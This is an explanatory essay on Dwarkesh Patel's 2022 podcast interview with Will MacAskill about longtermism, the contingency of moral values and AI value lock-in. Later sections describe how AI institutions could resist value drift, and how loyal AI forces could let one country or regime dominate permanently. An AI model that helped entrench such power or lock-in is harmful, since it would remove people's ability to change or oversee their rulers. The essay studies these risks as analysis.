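# Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 Interview with Will MacAskill on Longtermism and AI Value Lock-In

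## The interview and the book it was about

Dwarkesh Patel released *Will MacAskill*, a 56-minute podcast interview with the philosopher, on 9 August 2022, a week before MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States. The book defends longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks of our time. Patel had read the book before the interview and pressed MacAskill on three of its claims: that moral values are accidents of history, that artificial intelligence could fix one set of values in place for a very long time, and that people alive today can pick projects that will improve the distant future.

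MacAskill was then an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford and a research fellow at its Global Priorities Institute. He had also helped to found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find how to do the most good. He had co-founded three of its organisations: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities (80,000 Hours, 2022). In an interview with a book-trade newsletter, Shelf Awareness' *William MacAskill* (2022), he dated his main work on the book to the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 showed him how vulnerable an interconnected world is. He gave up the Oxford post in 2024 and now works at the research organisation Forethought on how society should prepare for very capable AI.

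Patel, then twenty-one, had begun interviewing writers and technologists in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He called the show The Lunar Society, after a dinner club in eighteenth-century Birmingham, and it is now the Dwarkesh Podcast. Effective altruism was a recurring subject on the show that summer. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Dwarkesh Podcast* lists three guests with ties to the movement in the five weeks before MacAskill: the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, the Oxford researcher Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The historical writer Charles Mann appeared five weeks after MacAskill and explained why he disagreed with him about longtermism.

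Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, was still operating at the time of the interview but collapsed that November. MacAskill told Patel that he was working closely with the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's new foundation, and Patel offered FTX and its 20 developers as an example of what a small group of talented people can do.

The episode most likely appeared on 9 August 2022, the date given by YouTube and My Podcast Data, though two other directories disagree. The Goodpods entry for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill* (2022) is dated 26 July, and the entry for Patel's *Will MacAskill* (2022) on Poderato, a Spanish-language directory, is dated 8 August. The July date seems unlikely because Patel was releasing roughly one episode a week and the Moorhouse interview went up on 27 July, so he would have had to release two interviews on consecutive days. The 8 August date may only reflect a time zone difference,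 since the running times on Poderato and My Podcast Data match to the second.

### The argument for longtermism

At no point in the 56 minutes does Patel ask MacAskill what longtermism is or why anyone should believe it. A listener needed the argument already. It has three premises, and the show notes to MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours, in Podcast Addict's *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022), put them in much this form:

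- Future people count morally, at least to some degree.
- There may be very many of them, and their lives could be very good.
- People alive now can affect whether they exist and how well their lives go.

MacAskill concludes that improving the lives of future generations is a key priority of our time.

The book uses a story about a broken bottle to argue that future people count. A hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail and expects a barefoot child to come along and cut herself on the shards. Most people think the hiker should pick them up, even if the child won't come for a year or a thousand years. The blogger Scott Alexander retells the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and adds a variation from a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. In that version, the hiker returns after ten years, sees a child cut herself, and asks how old she is. She is eight, and it would be very strange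 for the hiker to feel relieved that she did not exist when the bottle broke.

The claim about numbers is arithmetic. If humanity stays at about its present size of eight billion and each person lives eighty years, about 100 million people are born each year. Over another 500 million years, that comes to 50 quadrillion people, the book's figure. With a total that large, the exact weight given to each future person matters fairly little. If each counted for only a thousandth of a person alive today, together they would still outweigh the present population more than six thousand times over.

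The argument then depends on whether people today can improve those lives. The value of an action for future people is roughly their number, times the weight each of them gets, times the difference the action can be expected to make to each life. If that expected difference is zero, because the effects fade out or because good and bad results are equally likely, the action has no value for future people, however many there are. If someone mistakes a harmful action for a helpful one, the harm grows with the number of people. Alexander raises a related worry in Astral Codex Ten, that the argument might rest on stakes so large that nobody asks how likely an action is to succeed. He thinks MacAskill would reply that the odds are closer to one in a hundred than one in a hundred million. That is a claim about how history works, which moral philosophy can't settle.

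Most of Patel's questions about the future concerned whether anyone can deliberately bring about a distant result. He did not dispute that future people count or that there may be a great many of them. He came closest when he raised a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which competition among digital copies of human minds drives them all down to subsistence, with lives barely worth living. MacAskill answered that subsistence describes a balance between income and population growth and does not imply misery, so a digital mind could be very poor and in bliss all the time. Patel did not pursue the point.

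MacAskill sees two broad ways to help, according to EA Forum's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), an entry in the movement's own encyclopedia. One is to avert permanent catastrophes, so that there is a future at all. The book illustrates the stakes with a comparison borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills nine billion of the world's ten billion people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The second war kills only one billion more people than the first. Parfit nevertheless thought the step from the first war to the second was much worse than the step from peace to the first, because it also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards.

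The other way is to improve the values and institutions of the civilisation that survives, which MacAskill calls changing its trajectory. This improves the quality of future life, while preventing extinction increases its quantity. Alexander counts technological progress as a third method, but in the book MacAskill worries about long stagnation chiefly because it would make collapse more likely and might result in worse values becoming dominant. The interview spends little time on extinction. Patel was more interested in trajectories, which are a much harder case for a longtermist because it is less clear what it would mean to improve the morals of the thirtieth century than to prevent a nuclear war.

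### Five terms

MacAskill compares history to molten glass. The political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) quotes the comparison in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. Society can still take many shapes, but at some point it may cool and set into a good or bad one, or shatter. Most of the interview's vocabulary elaborates on this comparison.

*Contingency* is the degree to which an outcome could easily have been different. Which side of the road a country drives on is highly contingent, but having everyone drive on the same side is hardly contingent, since any society with cars would have adopted such a rule. MacAskill tends to measure contingency in time. When Patel opened by asking whether the success of effective altruism was a historical accident, MacAskill replied that it was, though on the order of decades. Without the particular people who happened to meet, something similar would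 probably have come along later. As evidence that chance played a part, he pointed to earlier versions that had not taken hold. The Mohists of ancient China defended an impartial morality and went to the aid of cities under siege. In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people should give most of their income to the very poor, but he won little support until around 2010.

A *moment of plasticity* is a period in which people can still shape values or institutions, before these become difficult to change. For example, two colleagues starting to share a job can divide the days however they like, but after three years each has built a life around the arrangement, and they have to negotiate to move even one day. MacAskill's own example was the United States Constitution, which he recalled took about four months to draft and which has been in force for more than two centuries.

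*Value lock-in* is an event after which the values of powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a narrow range for an extremely long time. A family trust can do this on a small scale if the founder's deed forbids later trustees to change its purposes, so the grandchildren must serve those purposes even if they find them silly. A value can last a long time without being locked in. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that Muslims still follow Muhammad's instruction not to eat pork, well over a thousand years later, but powerful people with quite different values have existed alongside them the whole time.

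The *long reflection* is a proposed period in which a safe society works out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. MacAskill wants people to have time to decide which values prevail through reason, empathy and debate, rather than letting whichever values happen to be ahead win.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A pocket calculator is not AGI because it can do long division better than any accountant but can't do the rest of an accountant's job. With AGI, an employer would have no reason of quality or cost to hire a person as an accountant, translator or manager. The book treats AGI as the most likely cause of lock-in, because rulers that are software need not age or die.

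### The conversation, the campaign and the transcript

Patel moved quickly between topics. He began with effective altruism and the worth of modern Western values, then asked whether inventions are as accidental as moral beliefs and which professions change history most. He then spent about eleven minutes on whether governments or companies can be made to care about the long term. The direct exchange on AI and lock-in comes halfway through the interview and lasts three minutes. The conversation then turns to the quality of the future, the economist Tyler Cowen's case for putting growth first, and the dangers of a more centralised world. The interview also covers fertility and scientific research, surveys of whether people find their lives worth living, the failings of academia, and a question about an all-potato diet, but these fall outside the three disputed claims.

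The conversation was an interview rather than a debate. Patel mostly put his objections as questions ("does that make the prospect of a long reflection dangerous?"), often followed up once, and moved on. His questions are good evidence of where he thought the book might be weak, but not of what he himself believed. MacAskill was answering aloud and quickly, and several times he conceded much of Patel's point.

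MacAskill was also in the middle of a publicity campaign that was unusually large for a philosopher. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, listed interviews with Sam Harris, Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss, Patel and Cowen, and coverage in the *New Yorker*, the *New York Times*, the BBC and many other outlets. Alexander had pre-ordered a copy of the book in March because the movement's leaders had asked everyone to. Klein's interview appeared on the same day as Patel's. Cowen recorded *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022) on 7 July, and Conversations with Tyler released it on 10 August. Harris's podcast, Making Sense, released *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022) on 14 August, and 80,000 Hours released a conversation of nearly three hours the next day. The American edition of the book went on sale on 16 August and the British edition on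 1 September.

MacAskill had soon given so many podcast interviews that Aaron Bergman (2022) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Which of Will MacAskill’s many recent podcast episodes would you recommend*, which ones were worth the time of people who already knew the basics. One reply put Patel's among the best three, with Klein's and Cowen's. A handful of forum comments is weak evidence of quality, but the recommendation fits an interview in which Patel skipped the introductory case and asked about the points where a sympathetic reader might still have doubts.

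The published transcript contains errors. At 4:30, in the one answer where MacAskill explains the long reflection, the term appears as "lumbar flexion", and a few words later "model inquiry" is presumably "moral inquiry". Further on, "possesses forever", said of a society that follows an ideology, must be "persists forever", and Patel's "second nation" looks like "stagnation". These are easy to correct from context, but others may not be, and a wrong word that happens to make sense is hard to notice. Unclear passages are therefore worth checking against the recording. The video's chapter marks, preserved in a copy of the description of Patel's *Longtermism, Effective Altruism, History, & Technology*, are all 55 seconds later than the transcript's, so the "lumbar flexion" passage comes at about 5:25 in the video.

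## If our values are an accident of history, are they any good?

Patel's second question took one of the book's own claims and drew an uncomfortable conclusion from it. If moral values are as contingent as MacAskill thinks, why should anyone suppose that modern Western values are good ones? Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A society's moral values depend heavily on historical accident.
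2. Modern Western values are therefore one draw from the many sets of values that history could have produced.
3. Before examining a draw, we should expect it to be middling.
4. People tend to approve of whatever values they grew up with, so our approval of ours is no evidence that we drew well.

If all four steps hold, our values are probably "mediocre, or worse", as Patel put it.

MacAskill first replied that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, which should make us suspect that we are very far from the moral truth. Patel said he was asking something slightly different, which was how our values compare with the alternatives. Our values could be better than the alternatives and still be far from the moral truth. MacAskill answered that we should start by expecting our values to be average, but that on inspection he thinks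 we have done better than that.

### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main evidence that values are contingent is the end of slavery. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) recounts how research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. This refuted the historian Eric Williams's 1944 claim that Britain abandoned slavery partly because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable. Williams also credited the spread of free-market ideas, and his economic explanation supported the view that any industrial society would have abolished slavery sooner or later.

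The book relies instead on Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University. Brown thinks the American Revolution turned slavery into a political question and left Britons arguing about what their empire was for. Several groups then found abolitionism useful for their own purposes. Evangelicals, for example, wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their denomination's identity. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the birth of an antislavery movement was the really unlikely event. Once a movement existed and every generation was contesting the issue, some law against slavery became far more likely. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable, and he sees no reason slavery could not have lasted into the early twentieth century.

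MacAskill goes further, and suggested in his own interview with 80,000 Hours that the odds of a society with today's technology having banned slavery might be 50/50. He pointed to the Netherlands, which was in some sense the first modern economy and could easily have industrialised first. Antislavery petitions there drew almost no signatures. Brown's date, the early twentieth century, is more cautious, although Brown also thinks that owners in a modern service economy would have found plenty of uses for slaves. He stresses that nobody can prove or disprove claims about what would have happened.

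The main rival explanation is that wealth changes values. A dialogue on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's earlier blog, attributes a similar view to Robin Hanson. If it is right, most rich societies would end up with values somewhat like ours, and Patel's argument would fail at its first step. Brown rejects it because the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. That counts against a general law that wealth produces values like ours, but a weaker version could still be true. Brown allows that democratisation may have helped by giving political influence to people who were too poor to own slaves and resented those who did.

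Eric Schliesser raises a different objection in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022). He argues that MacAskill credits moral campaigners with ending slavery and neglects revolution, war and the compensation of slaveowners. The book dwells on the Quaker Benjamin Lay but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. This is a serious historical omission, but it does less damage to the claim about contingency. Wars and revolutions are at least as accidental as petitions, and enslaved people resisted in every slave society, so their resistance can't by itself explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain and not in Rome.

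The journalist Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk, accepts its history of abolition but questions how well it supports longtermism. She thinks that without the abolitionists, slavery might have lasted decades or even centuries longer, until someone else organised against it in an equally favourable political climate. MacAskill's case for longtermism rests mostly on effects that last for millennia, so Piper regards abolition as an astonishing humanitarian triumph justified mainly by what it did for enslaved people, their children and their grandchildren.

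I think Piper is right about this, but the objection doesn't affect Patel's argument. Even if every possible history would have abolished slavery by the year 2300, it would still be partly luck that we have already done so, and Patel could still ask how good our present values are. But the abolition example can't show that a campaign today will make any difference in the year 12,000. For that, MacAskill needs some reason to think that values will stop changing, and he looks for it in AI.

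### Why inventions are less accidental than morals

Even if history is largely accidental, MacAskill thinks that technology mostly isn't in the long run, because growth gives societies a strong incentive to invent and gives those that do more weight in the world. He asked Patel to imagine thousands of societies of which only one is growing. As an illustration, if one of a thousand equal-sized economies grows by 2% a year and the rest don't grow, then whichever one it is, it will match all the others combined after about 350 years and make up 99% of the total after about 580.

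Patel noticed that one of MacAskill's examples seemed to suggest that technological progress isn't inevitable. The ancient Egyptians had an early version of the steam engine, but no industrial revolution followed. MacAskill conceded that before industrialisation an invention could have arrived centuries or even thousands of years earlier or later than it did, though he said ancient metalwork may not have been good enough for a working engine. He thinks few technologies since then would have been delayed by more than some decades. He estimates that Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder behind the Green Revolution, saved perhaps tens of millions of lives, rather than the billion he is sometimes credited with, because other people would have developed similar crops soon afterwards.

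He has also looked for cases where the world got stuck with an inferior technology and says he found almost none. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout is better came largely from its inventor. Even if it is better, anyone who expected to type for a million years would switch.

Nothing comparable pushes societies towards good values. A society can grow rich with bad values, which may then spread because it is rich. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that apparent moral convergence is often one powerful culture exporting its customs, and gave monogamy as an example. European states spread it through colonial rule, and other countries copied it along with many other things that seemed to go with success. This complicates Patel's picture of a random draw, because the values that dominate today come disproportionately from societies that were good at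 growing and conquering. That could make them better or worse than average.

MacAskill used Marx as his example of a thinker whose influence could have lasted. Patel objected that communism survived for less than a century. MacAskill agreed that Marx will not matter in the long term, but thought communism could have won the twentieth century and then used later technology to entrench itself. This hypothetical is much weaker evidence than the case of Borlaug, whose rivals were working on similar crops.

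### Judging our values by our values

MacAskill thinks we did better than average because of abolition, feminism, liberalism and democracy. He said these are all huge gains that we could have lost, and that if history were rerun, the result would probably be worse. He counted factory farming, which he considers an atrocity, against this view. The world might have avoided it if the Industrial Revolution had begun in India, where concern for animals goes back thousands of years.

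MacAskill's answer may be circular. Patel had just said that our approval of our own values is no evidence for them, and MacAskill replied with a list of things that people with our values approve of. In the world where the Nazis won, a philosopher could list what people there approve of, and they would find that list just as convincing.

MacAskill condemns factory farming, which most of his society accepts, so upbringing can't settle every moral judgement. This is only slightly reassuring, because he learned the standard he judges it by from that same society. As Wyman-McCarthy reads the book, MacAskill thinks we mainly need to stop doing things that most of us already sense are wrong. That would make our actions more consistent with our values, but a society with terrible values could also be consistent.

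There is a better reply for slavery, because some of the evidence against it comes from outside modern Western culture. Enslaved people in every period tried to escape, whether or not they had been taught liberal values. Even people in societies that practised slavery felt obliged to justify it. Brown's examples include Aristotle's doctrine that some people are slaves by nature and a Roman legal tradition that treated slavery as contrary to natural law but permitted by the law of nations. These excuses would be hard to explain if slavery looked wrong only because of our upbringing. The same reasoning applies, up to a point, to the subjection of women. It gives much less support to liberalism as a whole, which has had sincere critics among the people living under it.

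The moral gains MacAskill cites may not be independent pieces of evidence. Brown argues that the campaign against slavery made the women's rights movement more likely, and that the civil rights movement later did the same for gay rights. If one lucky event led to several of the gains, they show only that we were lucky once, and counting them separately exaggerates how far above average we are. MacAskill's answer to the charge of circularity therefore holds only in part. We have independent reason to think that we are better than average on slavery, but weaker reason to think so about our values in general.

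### Would a thousand years of reflection make things worse?

Patel then assumed that MacAskill was right and asked whether our having been lucky makes the long reflection dangerous. A society that spent a thousand years reconsidering its values might lose what it had gained by luck and regress to the mean. Patel also described moral progress as a random walk, but a random walk and regression to the mean are different processes with different consequences.

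In a random walk, each change is as likely to be an improvement as a deterioration, wherever the society stands. Its expected future position is therefore its current one, so it faces growing uncertainty but no expected loss. Suppose a society starts one unit above average and takes a hundred steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the total a standard deviation of one unit. The society has about a one in six chance of finishing below average and the same chance of finishing more than two units above it.

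A mean-reverting process does have an expected loss for anyone who starts above average. MacAskill accepts that some institutions behave like this. Later in the interview he explained the decline of old charitable foundations by saying that exceptional founders will probably have less exceptional successors. Applied to a whole society, with a term added for the influence of good arguments, the expected result of a period of reflection is

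E[new] = r·x + m

where *x* is how far the society stands above average, *r* is the share of that lead that persists, and *m* is the push from good reasons. Take *x* = 1 and *r* = 0.6. Without any push the society can expect to keep 0.6 of its lead, so reflection leaves it better off than it is now only if *m* is more than 0.4. For a society that starts at *x* = 2, the push has to exceed 0.8. So the more highly MacAskill rates our present values, the more he has to ask of reason.

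Over many periods the starting point stops mattering, and the expected position settles at *m*/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.2, a society that begins at 1 falls to 0.8, then 0.68, and eventually to 0.5. With *m* = 0.5, the same society rises to 1.25. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured *r* or *m*.

MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because what the best arguments support has some influence on what people believe. He called this influence "a weak force, unfortunately". In the formula, that means *m* is positive and probably small, which does not answer Patel's worry. The long reflection is supposed to strengthen the force by giving people safety and time to argue, but this is only a hope, since no society has yet experienced those conditions.

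MacAskill could also have answered that values will drift whether or not anyone reflects on them. With the numbers above, a society that drifts without reflecting would end the first period at 0.6 on average, and one that reflects with a push of 0.2 would end it at 0.8. Only a society that froze its values would stay at 1. Patel's objection therefore favours freezing present values over reflecting on them, which is hard to defend for anyone who also suspects, as his first question suggested, that those values are mediocre.

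Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, wrote that expert deliberation has probably not been a large force in changing values so far, and that he does not expect it to become one. A later post, Overcoming Bias' *Old Folks See Culture Change*, gives some of his reasons. In his lifetime, Americans have become less religious and less militaristic, more accepting of homosexuality and more attentive to their children. Hanson says the arguments now offered for such changes were familiar long ago, when people rejected them, and he thinks people mostly copied the values of those they considered prestigious.

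One man's recollections are weak evidence, and an old argument can still persuade a new generation. But the history of abolition and MacAskill's own remarks give Hanson some support. Many eighteenth-century Britons sensed that slavery was wrong and did nothing about it. Brown insists that ideals were not enough and that opposing slavery also had to seem useful to important people. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he could not name anyone who had gained power and then hired advisers, including moral philosophers, to try to change their ideology.

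### From the long reflection to viatopia

Hanson had criticized the long reflection in an earlier post on Overcoming Bias. Its supporters had proposed that it last anywhere from centuries to "a million years or something", as MacAskill put it in 2018. Hanson thinks that only something like a world government could prevent practically irreversible change for so long, because small, uncoordinated choices add up to it within decades. People would get used to a static society and come to prefer it, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

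In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader idea than the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody can yet say what that future looks like. The long reflection is now one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. MacAskill keeps its central idea, that people should secure good conditions for choosing a future before they choose one. He still wants very low risks of catastrophe, a wide range of options and debate in which better arguments win. He also adds goods that would be useful whatever a society's aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war.

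The biggest change is in how long the reflection might take. MacAskill (2026) says in a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that it might not need to last long in calendar time, given how much thinking advanced AI could do. He had already suggested in 2022 that it might take about a decade. This weakens Hanson's objection, since a world that pauses for ten years needs far less policing than one that pauses for ten thousand. It helps with Patel's objection only if values drift with calendar time. If they drift with each round of argument, a decade of very fast thinking could contain as much drift as a millennium of ordinary thinking.

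Another footnote defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with an even chance of 100 or nothing just qualifies. A society whose values were likely to regress badly would fail this test. Patel's problem therefore cannot be ruinous in a viatopia, by definition, but it is difficult to recognise a viatopia in advance.

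MacAskill has said a little about what to look for. In a summary of their February 2026 interview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that MacAskill compared the task to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. MacAskill also wants power widely spread, partly because he thinks people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values.

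Whether reflection would then improve anything still depends on the force that MacAskill called weak in 2022. Replying to the forum post, Wei Dai, who has also written about the long reflection, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that moral views are largely a way of competing for status. Dai thinks a solution would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough that everyone comes to agree with it.

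## Could AI fix one set of values for good?

MacAskill thinks AI might bring moral change to an end at a time when several very different sets of values could still win. He told Patel that the present is a moment of plasticity for two reasons. People with opposed moral views can now argue with one another instantly, so any of several views might become the most popular, and the chance to influence the outcome could disappear within decades. His argument has four premises:

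1. AI can remove the main causes of change in the values of the powerful, which are death and gradual drift.
2. One ideology comes to dominate the world.
3. This happens before people have settled other star systems.
4. The AI serves values that humans chose.

If the first three are true, the dominant ideology could last about as long as civilisation. The fourth matters for what people do today, because improving human values beforehand helps only if human values are the ones that last.

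MacAskill told Patel that he did not think such control was very likely this century, but put it at "10% or something". He gave no breakdown, but even this low figure means taking each of the first three premises seriously. If they are equally likely, each given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 46% for the joint probability to be 10%.

### Is society more open to change now than it will be later?

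Schliesser objects that MacAskill makes the molten glass comparison without offering a measure of how plastic a society is, and that MacAskill sometimes describes the modern world as homogeneous. The book likens our time to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for influence. Schliesser points out that historians also call this era the Warring States period, and he thinks the absence of an empire is good for variety. He thinks MacAskill should study the institutions that prevent empires instead of treating technology as the cause of lock-in. MacAskill's precedent for AI is writing, which let ideas last for thousands of years but also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation.

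Schliesser is right that MacAskill relies on impressions when he claims that society is unusually plastic today. But MacAskill only needs to show that nobody has yet settled which values will last and that somebody could.

The Chinese example also shows how hard it used to be to fix one set of values for good, so MacAskill's argument depends on AI making this possible. The Qin rulers, who favoured Legalist ideas, burned books and executed scholars, according to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, yet Confucian thought survived. Confucians then rose slowly under the Han dynasty. One historian counts only six Confucian officials during the half-century reign of Emperor Wudi, who is traditionally credited with their success, and twelve in leading positions during Emperor Xuan's 25-year reign.

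### How an AI could keep its values

The book refers readers to a 2022 version of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) for the details. The paper argues that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible, but says little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

They begin with how an institution could remember its founders' values. The Bible records too little of its writers' views to show what they would think about a dilemma created by a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning how an institution's founders would want it to handle difficult cases.

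An institution can also use digital copies to correct errors. Suppose it keeps several copies of its founding values, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. At each check, the institution adopts the majority version and repairs the others. At one check a century, a million years would require 10,000 checks.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is corrupt at one check | Chance that this happens at least once in a million years |
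|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.3% |

A few extra copies make a big difference, and real error-correcting codes are more efficient than simple copying. Storing the copies in different places guards against losing them all to one earthquake or fire.

All of this protects data, but an AI with a perfect record of its original values could still stop caring about them. It has to keep learning to act competently, and in humans, at least, learning changes habits and intuitions that are mixed up with values. Its concepts may shift too. An AI whose goal is to preserve democracy might gradually change its idea of what a democracy is.

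Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could often reset its AIs to a tested state, and copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start up the original version, which has had no time to drift, and explain the situation to it. It could also brief many copies separately, presenting the arguments in different orders, and take a majority vote. If an argument still caused trouble, the institution could refuse to consider it, or even stop all progress in philosophy.

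A vote helps only when the copies go wrong for separate reasons. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a persuasive argument would convert every copy that hears it, a vote among a million copies will still fail one time in a thousand. The researchers are confident in their claims about preserving information and holding on to power, but less certain about motivation, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

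Hanson doubts that immortality does much to stabilise values. He writes on Overcoming Bias that firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly as the systems around it change. *AGI and Lock-in* itself cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

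The values of firms and nations change partly because their people come and go. MacAskill made this point to Patel about companies, whose managers and shareholders mostly don't care whether the company lasts. An institution staffed by copies of one AI would not have that problem. His later essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adds that even mortal rulers could preserve their values by designing their successors, or a whole population, to share them. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

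Hanson's software example is harder to answer. A program that never changes eventually fails in a changing world, and an AI that adapts may drift from its original values. An institution can avoid this problem by preventing the world from changing, and Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. But an institution can impose stagnation only if it has no serious rivals, so the case for stable values depends heavily on showing that an institution could dominate the world.

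### Could one ideology come to dominate?

Patel asked whether it is good, on balance, that the world's policymakers can reach a consensus. They might use it to restrain a dangerous technology, or to block something useful such as human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. MacAskill agreed that this kind of integration has both effects. He called the ban on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, one of the great events of the past fifty years, but he feared a single worldwide culture. He favoured strong treaties on a few global problems, such as climate change and new weapons of mass destruction, and wanted countries to be free to differ on everything else.

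Patel replied that federations tend to gather power at the centre even when their constitutions limit it, and gave the United States and the European Union as examples. MacAskill conceded that this could be a worry, depending on whether the culture at the centre was liberal and open to moral change. But he also thinks culture is largely an accident of history, so relying on it offers little protection.

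Hanson has a related objection to two of the book's proposals, the long reflection and international rules to stop any one country becoming too populous. He thinks that a body strong enough to enforce either could itself bring about lock-in, and that MacAskill overlooks this. The book does acknowledge a "lock-in paradox", in which people must make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, but those institutions might not stay within their limits.

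The 2025 essay gives more reason for concern, because two countries could build their military and police AIs to obey a treaty, inspect each other's systems, and so bind themselves indefinitely. In 2022 MacAskill offered narrow treaties as a way to cooperate without a world government. An AI-enforced treaty could permanently ban biological weapons, which might be welcome, but two governments could also use one to protect each other's regimes.

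Schliesser has a different reason for thinking global dominance is far-fetched. He notes that *AGI and Lock-in* describes most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the dominant institution, which he considers a utopian hope for world peace. But the book says conquest may be the most likely route to dominance, and the 2025 essay describes how a country with a small lead in AI could pull far ahead.

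This depends on whether growth keeps accelerating. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate and one is six months behind, the ratio between them stays constant, but it widens if their growth rates keep rising. Suppose each country's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before its growth would become infinite, and the follower would reach that point six months after the leader. A year before the leader's date, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower. A month before, it is seven times as capable. No real economy would follow this curve to its end, but it shows why a lead of months could matter.

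Hanson has long doubted that one AI would rapidly outgrow everyone else, and he thinks *What We Owe The Future* offers no other plausible route to a takeover. The book's notes say that lock-in might result from the combined effects of many AI systems, but they list possibilities without explaining how one power would win. Before the book appeared, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took a middle position in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He argued that technology could largely remove ageing, generational turnover and natural disasters as sources of change, but was less likely to remove competition between societies. He thought that competition might or might not last.

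### Obedient machines

Patel returned to the concentration of power in a March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. The US Department of War had declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce in government, the military and business within twenty years. Researchers usually describe alignment as getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend. Patel points out that solving alignment in this sense could give a government millions of AI soldiers and officials who never question an order, so he asks whom the AIs should obey.

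He gives two examples of people disobeying in ways that such a workforce might not. In 1989 East German border guards refused to fire on people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and, against protocol, did not report it to his superiors. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many coups and revolutions have succeeded because soldiers or security forces joined them or stood aside, and that a government that replaced these people with loyal AIs would no longer face that danger.

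Surveillance is also becoming cheap. Patel estimates that an AI could examine a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, the same surveillance would cost $30 million a year after three years.

Patel expects many companies to be able to build powerful AI, which makes a takeover by any one of them less likely. But he doesn't think competition will restrain governments. If the leading companies refuse to help with surveillance, he argues, another supplier will have an equally good model within a year. He opposes letting the government decide what values AIs should have, because a would-be despot could make terms such as "catastrophic risk" mean almost anything. He prefers laws against particular harmful uses, and a norm against AI surveillance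 and censorship like the one against using nuclear weapons. He admits he doesn't know how to design broader regulation that a government couldn't abuse.

The essay makes lock-in look easier within one country, and harder for a single company, than MacAskill suggested in the interview. Neither point settles whether one ideology could dominate the world. MacAskill noted in 2025 that a country that had fixed its own values would affect the distant future if it later became dominant or kept a stable share of global power.

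### Would settling space prevent it?

Patel suggested in 2022 that space would protect diversity, asking how well rulers could control people millions of light years away. MacAskill agreed that many independent settlements would stay different for a very long time, since a settled solar system would be very hard to conquer once no major technologies were left to discover. But he worried that one power might take control before space settlement began.

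Patel's objection works against rulers who govern by sending orders, since exchanging messages with a colony a thousand light years away would take two thousand years. But rulers who had solved the problem of keeping values stable would not need to send orders. Finnveden and colleagues point out that each expedition could carry a copy of the same AI, along with a procedure for resolving any differences if two colonies later met. Distance would therefore protect diversity only if the settlers left with different values, or with values that could change.

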